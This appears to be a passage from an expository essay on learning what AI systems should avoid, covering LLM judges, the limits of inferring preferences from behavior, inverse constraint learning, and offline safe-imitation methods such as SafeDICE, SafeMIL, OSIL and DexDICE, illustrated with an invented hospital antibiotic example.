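The hardest objection is that the language models that apply the rules learned from much the same text as the models they assess. Companies cannot pay people to check every answer, so they increasingly use language models as judges. Anthropic, for example, has Claude models use the constitution to write training examples and rank possible answers. Zeng and colleagues compared GPT-5's judgments of 300 answers about revised guidelines with those of two clinicians. GPT-5 judged that 57.3% of the answers fully incorporated the revision, while the clinicians judged that 52.0% did. GPT-5 agreed with the clinicians' joint verdict 85.3% of the time,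 nearly as often as the clinicians had agreed with each other before discussing their differences (88.0%).

GPT-5 was only modestly lenient, but it had the verified recommendation to check against. A judge that relies on its own knowledge can make the same error it is supposed to catch. If GPT-4 had judged kidney estimates from its own knowledge, the inflated results for Black patients would have looked correct to it because it used a multiplier of 1.153 itself. The 2021 formula would have given it a standard that did not come from the same text.

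## Methods that learn what to avoid from marked examples

People wrote most of the specifications that caught the harms described so far, including the four hazard definitions for sepsis and the ratio test in employment law. Writing them is slow, and the writers miss harms they don't think of or can't define with their data. A program might instead learn the missing specification, either from ordinary behavior or from a few examples someone has marked as bad.

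### Why behavior alone does not reveal aims

Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital always prescribes the older antibiotic. We can't tell from the prescriptions whether the doctor doesn't care about hearing loss, or cares a great deal but doesn't know that the drug causes it.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They describe a person with two functions. The reward R gives the value the person places on each action in each situation. The planner p turns a reward into behavior, and it contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. Together they produce the person's policy π:

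p(R) = π

An observer sees only π. The proof assumes that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more data of the same kind can't help. Even then, at least three very different pairs fit the doctor's behavior:

| Kind of agent | Value of the older antibiotic | Value of the newer antibiotic | How the agent chooses | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest value | Older |
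| Perverse, with the opposite aim | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest value | Older |
| Without any aim | 0 | 0 | Follows a fixed habit | Older |

For any policy a person follows, a rational agent will behave exactly like that person if its reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. Every other reward also fits the person's behavior, because one possible planner, the process that turns a reward into a policy, outputs the person's policy whatever the reward is. Without assumptions about the planner, an assistant trying to serve the person can't rule out a loss at least half as large as the worst possible one.

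A preference for simple explanations would not eliminate these pairs, even though they look contrived. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Any pair that fits, including the true one, can be turned into π by one short step, applying p to R, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than π itself. Each of the three pairs in the table needs only π and a few short instructions, so all three are close to as simple as a fitting pair can be. Reversing the sign of both the aim and the planner also takes very little code, so a sensible account of someone's aims is about as simple as one that reverses them.

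The simplicity result depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true pair is very short. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the other three. They argue that it would have to include a great deal of detail about human biases, and that people disagree about what counts as a bias. But even if the sensible pair were as simple as the others, simplicity would not single it out.

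Knowing how someone reached a decision can help. In one example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may have calculated from the cards that she will probably win money. Or she may have judged from Bob's confidence that she will lose, and called because she is attracted to him and wants him to win. Her action is the same in both cases, so a record of it doesn't show her reasoning, and hospital databases rarely record the reasoning behind decisions.

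People still infer each other's aims, and often agree about them. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share normative assumptions, their term for beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. One such assumption is that doctors don't want patients to lose their hearing. A program can't learn this from prescriptions alone, so its designers have to supply it in some form.

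### Learning rules from what people avoid

Inverse constraint learning assumes that the designers know the reward and that the people in the data pursue it fairly competently. If those people consistently pass up an option that would earn a high reward, the method infers that a rule forbids it.

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that people choose each permitted course of action with a probability proportional to exp(R), where R is its total reward. They look for the rule that makes the recorded behavior most likely. Let m be the share of behavior that would break a proposed rule if people cared only about the reward. Ruling out that share makes everything else 1/(1 − m) times as likely. For N independent demonstrations:

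likelihood with the rule ÷ likelihood without it = (1/(1 − m))ᴺ if nobody breaks the rule, and 0 if anyone does

Suppose people want to take the shortest route, and the model predicts that 30% of them will cut across a lawn. If ten people all walk around it, their behavior is about 35 times as likely under a rule against crossing as it is without one. If nine walk around and one crosses, the likelihood under the rule is zero, so the method classifies crossing as allowed.

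Scobee and Sastry tested the method on 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor, after first learning the reward from walks without the obstacle. The method correctly inferred that something was blocking the middle of the room, though it also marked three clear squares as forbidden. In a simulated grid, it missed a ban on one diagonal move because nobody would have wanted to make that move.

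At the invented hospital, the method could not learn a rule against the older antibiotic, because doctors prescribed it 540 times and even one prescription would have ruled that out. The method could still learn to forbid a tenfold dose if no doctor ordered one and the reward made it look attractive. Like a check on data support, it therefore forbids the harms that doctors avoided and permits the ones they commonly caused. Scobee and Sastry note that if the method could choose any set of constraints, it would always forbid everything missing from the demonstrations, which is a support constraint. To avoid this, they add simple rules one at a time and stop when another rule would barely improve the fit.

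They also hoped to relax the requirement that nobody breaks a rule. A softer method could compare how often people do something with how often the reward predicts they would. If the model predicts that 30% of people will cross the lawn and only 3% do, most people are probably following a rule. This would not help at the hospital, because the two antibiotics cure equally well. A reward for cures predicts that doctors will use them about equally, but doctors used the harmful one more.

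Later work has kept the assumption of a known reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that without this assumption, many combinations of rewards and constraints could account for the same demonstrations. This is a narrower form of the problem Armstrong and Mindermann describe. In *Learning Constraints from Offline Demonstrations via Superior Distribution Correction Estimation*, Quan, Xu and Liu (2024) infer constraints from a fixed dataset, but they also use observed rewards and experts' preferences.

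### Subtracting the bad examples

Another approach is to ask people to mark some recorded runs as undesirable. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) point out in *SafeDICE* that these examples often accumulate without extra effort, as with data from crashed cars or toxic chatbot replies that users report. A mark gives some information about what people find unacceptable, which the recorded behavior alone does not. But it applies to a whole run, so it doesn't identify the step that went wrong.

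SafeDICE starts with a small set of marked runs and a larger unmarked set that mixes good and bad behavior. One might train a policy to be as different as possible from the marked runs, but the usual measure of difference, the KL divergence, has no upper limit. Training can push it toward infinity without producing sensible behavior. (*UNIQ* (2024) also tries to maximize the distance from undesired behavior, and uses the unmarked runs to help estimate its objective.) Jang and colleagues use subtraction instead. If a share α of the unmarked data is bad, then:

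good behavior = (unmarked behavior − α × marked behavior) ÷ (1 − α)

SafeDICE treats each kind of behavior as a distribution over situations and actions. α is unknown, so SafeDICE uses the largest value that doesn't make any probability negative. This estimate is close to the true value if the bad runs contain some action that almost never appears in good ones. The program then imitates what is left after the subtraction.

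### From a marked run to a cost for each step

*SafeMIL* (Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran, 2025) learns a safety cost from 50 marked runs and 200 unmarked ones, with no information about rewards or costs. It has to identify which steps made the marked runs bad.

A neural network assigns each combination of situation and action a cost between 0 and 1. At first these costs are arbitrary. The program draws a "bag" of short segments from the marked runs and another from the unmarked runs, usually 128 segments each. It adds up the estimated costs within each segment, with a discount for later steps, and averages the totals over the bag to get a score, S. It then adjusts the network to reduce

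loss = −log[exp(S_marked) ÷ (exp(S_marked) + exp(S_unmarked))]

The loss falls as the marked bag's score rises above the unmarked bag's. After many comparisons, steps more common in marked runs tend to have high costs, and steps more common in unmarked runs tend to have low ones. Learning from labels on groups instead of individual items is called multiple instance learning.

The bags are needed because some unmarked runs are also bad. If only 10% of the unmarked runs are good, comparing one marked run with one unmarked run will usually mean comparing two bad runs. A bag of 128 unmarked runs will contain at least one good run more than 99.999% of the time, which lowers the bag's average cost if the bad runs have similar costs. The argument is slightly weaker for segments, because a segment of a bad run may be harmless, but the averages should still differ.

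Finally, the program adds up the estimated cost C of each unmarked run and imitates the runs, weighting each by exp(−C/β). With β = 0.5, the value Burnwal and colleagues used, a run with an estimated cost of 0.5 counts about 55 times as much as one with a cost of 2.5. The resulting policy imitates the people or systems in the data, but mostly those whose runs look least like the marked examples.

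### Results on six simulated tasks

Burnwal and colleagues compared SafeMIL with other methods on three simulated robots that had to move quickly without breaking a speed limit, and on three navigation tasks with hazards to avoid. The table shows each method's cost, with its return in brackets, both relative to a policy trained with the true rewards and costs. A cost of 0 or a return of 1 matches that policy, and a negative cost is better. The rival method T-REX-WBC learns to rank every unmarked run above every marked one.

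| Task | Plain imitation | SafeDICE | T-REX-WBC | SafeMIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 14.7 (0.97) | 6.9 (0.97) | 9.3 (0.96) | 1.2 (0.99) |
| Swimmer | 89.8 (0.87) | 142.6 (0.88) | 60.4 (0.80) | 10.2 (0.87) |
| Ant | 38.5 (1.00) | 41.0 (1.01) | 25.7 (0.99) | 0.9 (0.95) |
| Circling near a boundary | 83.4 (1.08) | 65.4 (1.04) | 4.8 (0.88) | 39.2 (0.94) |
| Reaching goals | 10.3 (1.70) | 11.1 (1.75) | 11.0 (1.59) | 5.6 (1.46) |
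| Pressing buttons | −10.7 (1.02) | −11.1 (1.08) | −15.1 (0.90) | −10.3 (0.95) |

SafeMIL had the lowest cost on four of the six tasks and lost little return on the three with speed limits. T-REX-WBC did far better on the circling task. On the button task, SafeMIL had the highest cost, although every method beat the reference. Burnwal and colleagues summarize the results as a median improvement of 3.7 times over the best rival, but ratios are hard to interpret when costs are measured from a reference. The ratio for the ant is about 30 largely because SafeMIL's figure is very close to zero.

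The marks in this experiment were also unusually good. Burnwal and colleagues chose them using the simulator's hand-written costs, taking marked runs from the quarter of the data with the highest costs and good runs from the quarter with the lowest. The average cost of the marked runs was between 7 and 27 times that of the good ones. The experiment is good evidence that SafeMIL can recover a cost that someone has already defined and applied correctly, but it doesn't test whether people would notice the harms.

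### Fewer marks, wrong marks and missing behavior

The same three researchers made the data more realistic in a second method, which Burnwal, Bhatt and Ravindran (2026) present in *OSIL*. Its unmarked set includes runs with every level of cost, instead of only very good and very bad ones. OSIL also learns a cost for each step, but then estimates the total future cost of each action. The policy minimizes:

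imitation error + α × estimated future cost

α sets how much the cost matters, and it rises when the policy's choices look more dangerous than those in the data. The imitation term serves as a proxy for the unknown reward. Burnwal and colleagues prove that a policy close to the one that produced the data earns nearly as much reward, and they assume that the recorded runs earned high reward. By their measure, OSIL was nearly 2.8 times as safe as the best rival across the same six tasks.

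They also ran OSIL with the learned cost and with the true cost to compare the two. Performance was almost identical on the three speed-limit tasks, but the true cost worked better on the circling task. On the other two tasks, the learned cost kept harm low but reduced the return.

On the circling task, safety gradually declined as the number of marked runs fell from 50 to 20, 10 and 5. It also declined as more of the marks were wrong, though OSIL still did better than the other methods when 20% of the marked runs were ordinary ones. In a harder test on two tasks, the researchers added low-reward runs to the dangerous ones in the marked set, and none of the methods learned a safe policy. There are many ways to earn little reward, and a small marked set could not cover them and still contain enough dangerous runs.

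Marked examples can therefore also miss some kinds of harm. If one kind appears in 5% of bad runs, a random sample of 50 bad runs has about an 8% chance of missing it, and a sample of 5 has about a 77% chance. Burnwal and colleagues warn that an agent may fail to avoid important behaviors missing from the marked set. They add that the method can reproduce the biases of the people who choose the examples, and that regulators may need to oversee how developers collect these examples.

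### A habit on both sides of the line

More marks would not help if the reviewers don't recognize the harm. Suppose a hospital's doctors mostly choose between the two antibiotics but sometimes give a double dose by mistake. Reviewers know double doses are dangerous and mark some of the stays that include one. They consider the older antibiotic normal, so it appears in both marked and unmarked stays. The table uses invented shares of all prescriptions and treats each prescription as a separate decision.

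| Prescription | Marked stays | Unmarked stays | Difference | After SafeDICE's subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dose | 20% | 2% | +18 points | 0% |
| Older antibiotic, normal dose | 44% | 53.9% | −9.9 points | 55% |
| Newer antibiotic, normal dose | 36% | 44.1% | −8.1 points | 45% |

SafeDICE sets α = 0.02/0.20 = 0.1, the largest value that leaves no share negative. The subtraction removes all the double doses, as it should, but the older antibiotic's share rises from 53.9% to 55%.

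A penalty learned by comparing bags would have the same gap. The comparison raises the penalty for double doses because they are more common in the marked stays, and lowers it for normal doses of both antibiotics because they are more common in the unmarked ones. The older antibiotic would end up with a penalty near zero, which a later user could easily mistake for evidence that it is safe.

### Letting outcomes choose the marks

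The hospital could mark patients by what happened to them instead of by whether a reviewer objected to their treatment. Suppose that in the original records, 540 patients received the older antibiotic, and follow-up tests show that 10% of them lost their hearing and nobody else did. The hospital marks those 54 patients. All of them received the older antibiotic, compared with 54% of patients overall, so SafeDICE's subtraction removes the drug entirely. The newer antibiotic then makes up 99% of what remains.

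Subtraction works much better than deleting the same 54 records, which would leave the drug well supported and apparently harmless. It treats the injured patients as examples of a pattern and removes the whole pattern. It doesn't require knowing in advance which drug caused the hearing loss, as long as someone measures the patients' hearing.

Marks based on outcomes can also lead a method to avoid the wrong behavior when a confounder affects the outcome. In the thought experiment about heart drugs, the patients who had stopped the drug were sicker and died more often. If the hospitals marked every death, patients without the drug would make up 34% of the marked records but only 25% of all records. SafeDICE would therefore treat withholding the drug as the behavior to avoid, and its policy would give the drug to everyone. The marks would be accurate, because every marked patient did die, but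 they would lead to the same error as the survival reward.

### Marking safe behavior instead

Seo, Shyn and colleagues (2026), in *DexDICE*, reverse the labels. They use one set of demonstrations from people or systems that carefully follow safety guidelines but may perform poorly, and another from those that perform well but may break the guidelines. Their policy stays as close as possible to the high performers while taking only actions that have support in the safe demonstrations:

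minimize KL(d ‖ d_P), subject to support(d) ⊆ support(d_S)

Here d is the policy's distribution over situations and actions, d_P is the high performers', and d_S is the safe demonstrators'. Unlike a KL penalty toward the safe group, the constraint limits which actions the policy can take but not how often it takes them. If a cautious driver uses a fast, safe route only once in twenty trips, the learned policy could still use it every time.

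Seo and colleagues prove that a policy that meets the constraint exactly will, with high probability, never enter an unsafe region. But the proof relies on the safe demonstrations actually being safe. If careful doctors at the invented hospital follow guidelines that don't mention hearing loss, they may sometimes prescribe the older antibiotic. The drug would then have support among the safe demonstrations, so the policy could prescribe it to everyone if the high performers did.

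Seo and colleagues also tested DexDICE on a real mobile robot, using demonstrations from people who steered it remotely, and report that it did substantially better than rival methods. This test is closer to using human records than those of SafeMIL and OSIL, which used only simulated robots. But the researchers had separate safe and high-performing demonstrations, whereas ordinary hospital or moderation records mix careful and careless decisions. A test on patient records would also be harder to score, because a hospital can't measure exactly how unsafe each step was, as a simulator can.

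### What marks and written costs can each cover

Written costs work well when designers can define the harm. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) give their program a cost at every step and report that it met the safety limits on every task they tested. Their tasks come from the same benchmark family as SafeMIL's, but the results are not directly comparable.

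Marking examples may not take less effort than writing a rule. Marking fifty examples is much less work than labeling every step by hand, but a written rule labels the steps automatically. The four sepsis definitions took several rounds to refine but then covered almost a million decisions. Marks save the most effort when experts can recognize bad behavior but can't easily write it as a formula. Burnwal and colleagues give toxic conversation and robotic surgery as examples.

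A written rule can also forbid something that has never happened. No doctor at the invented hospital has ordered a tenfold dose, so there are no such cases to mark, but a pharmacist could write a limit in a minute. Marking requires examples, and for severe harms that can mean waiting until someone gets hurt. But marked injuries can reveal a pattern that no rule-writer suspected, as the hearing tests did.

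A written limit is also easier for others to check than a learned cost. A hospital committee can read the limit, notice that it omits hearing loss and ask for a change. A learned cost is the output of a neural network, so the committee would have to test it on particular treatments. In the example with the double doses, the committee would find a cost near zero for the older antibiotic, but it would recognize the mistake only if it already had some reason to suspect the drug.
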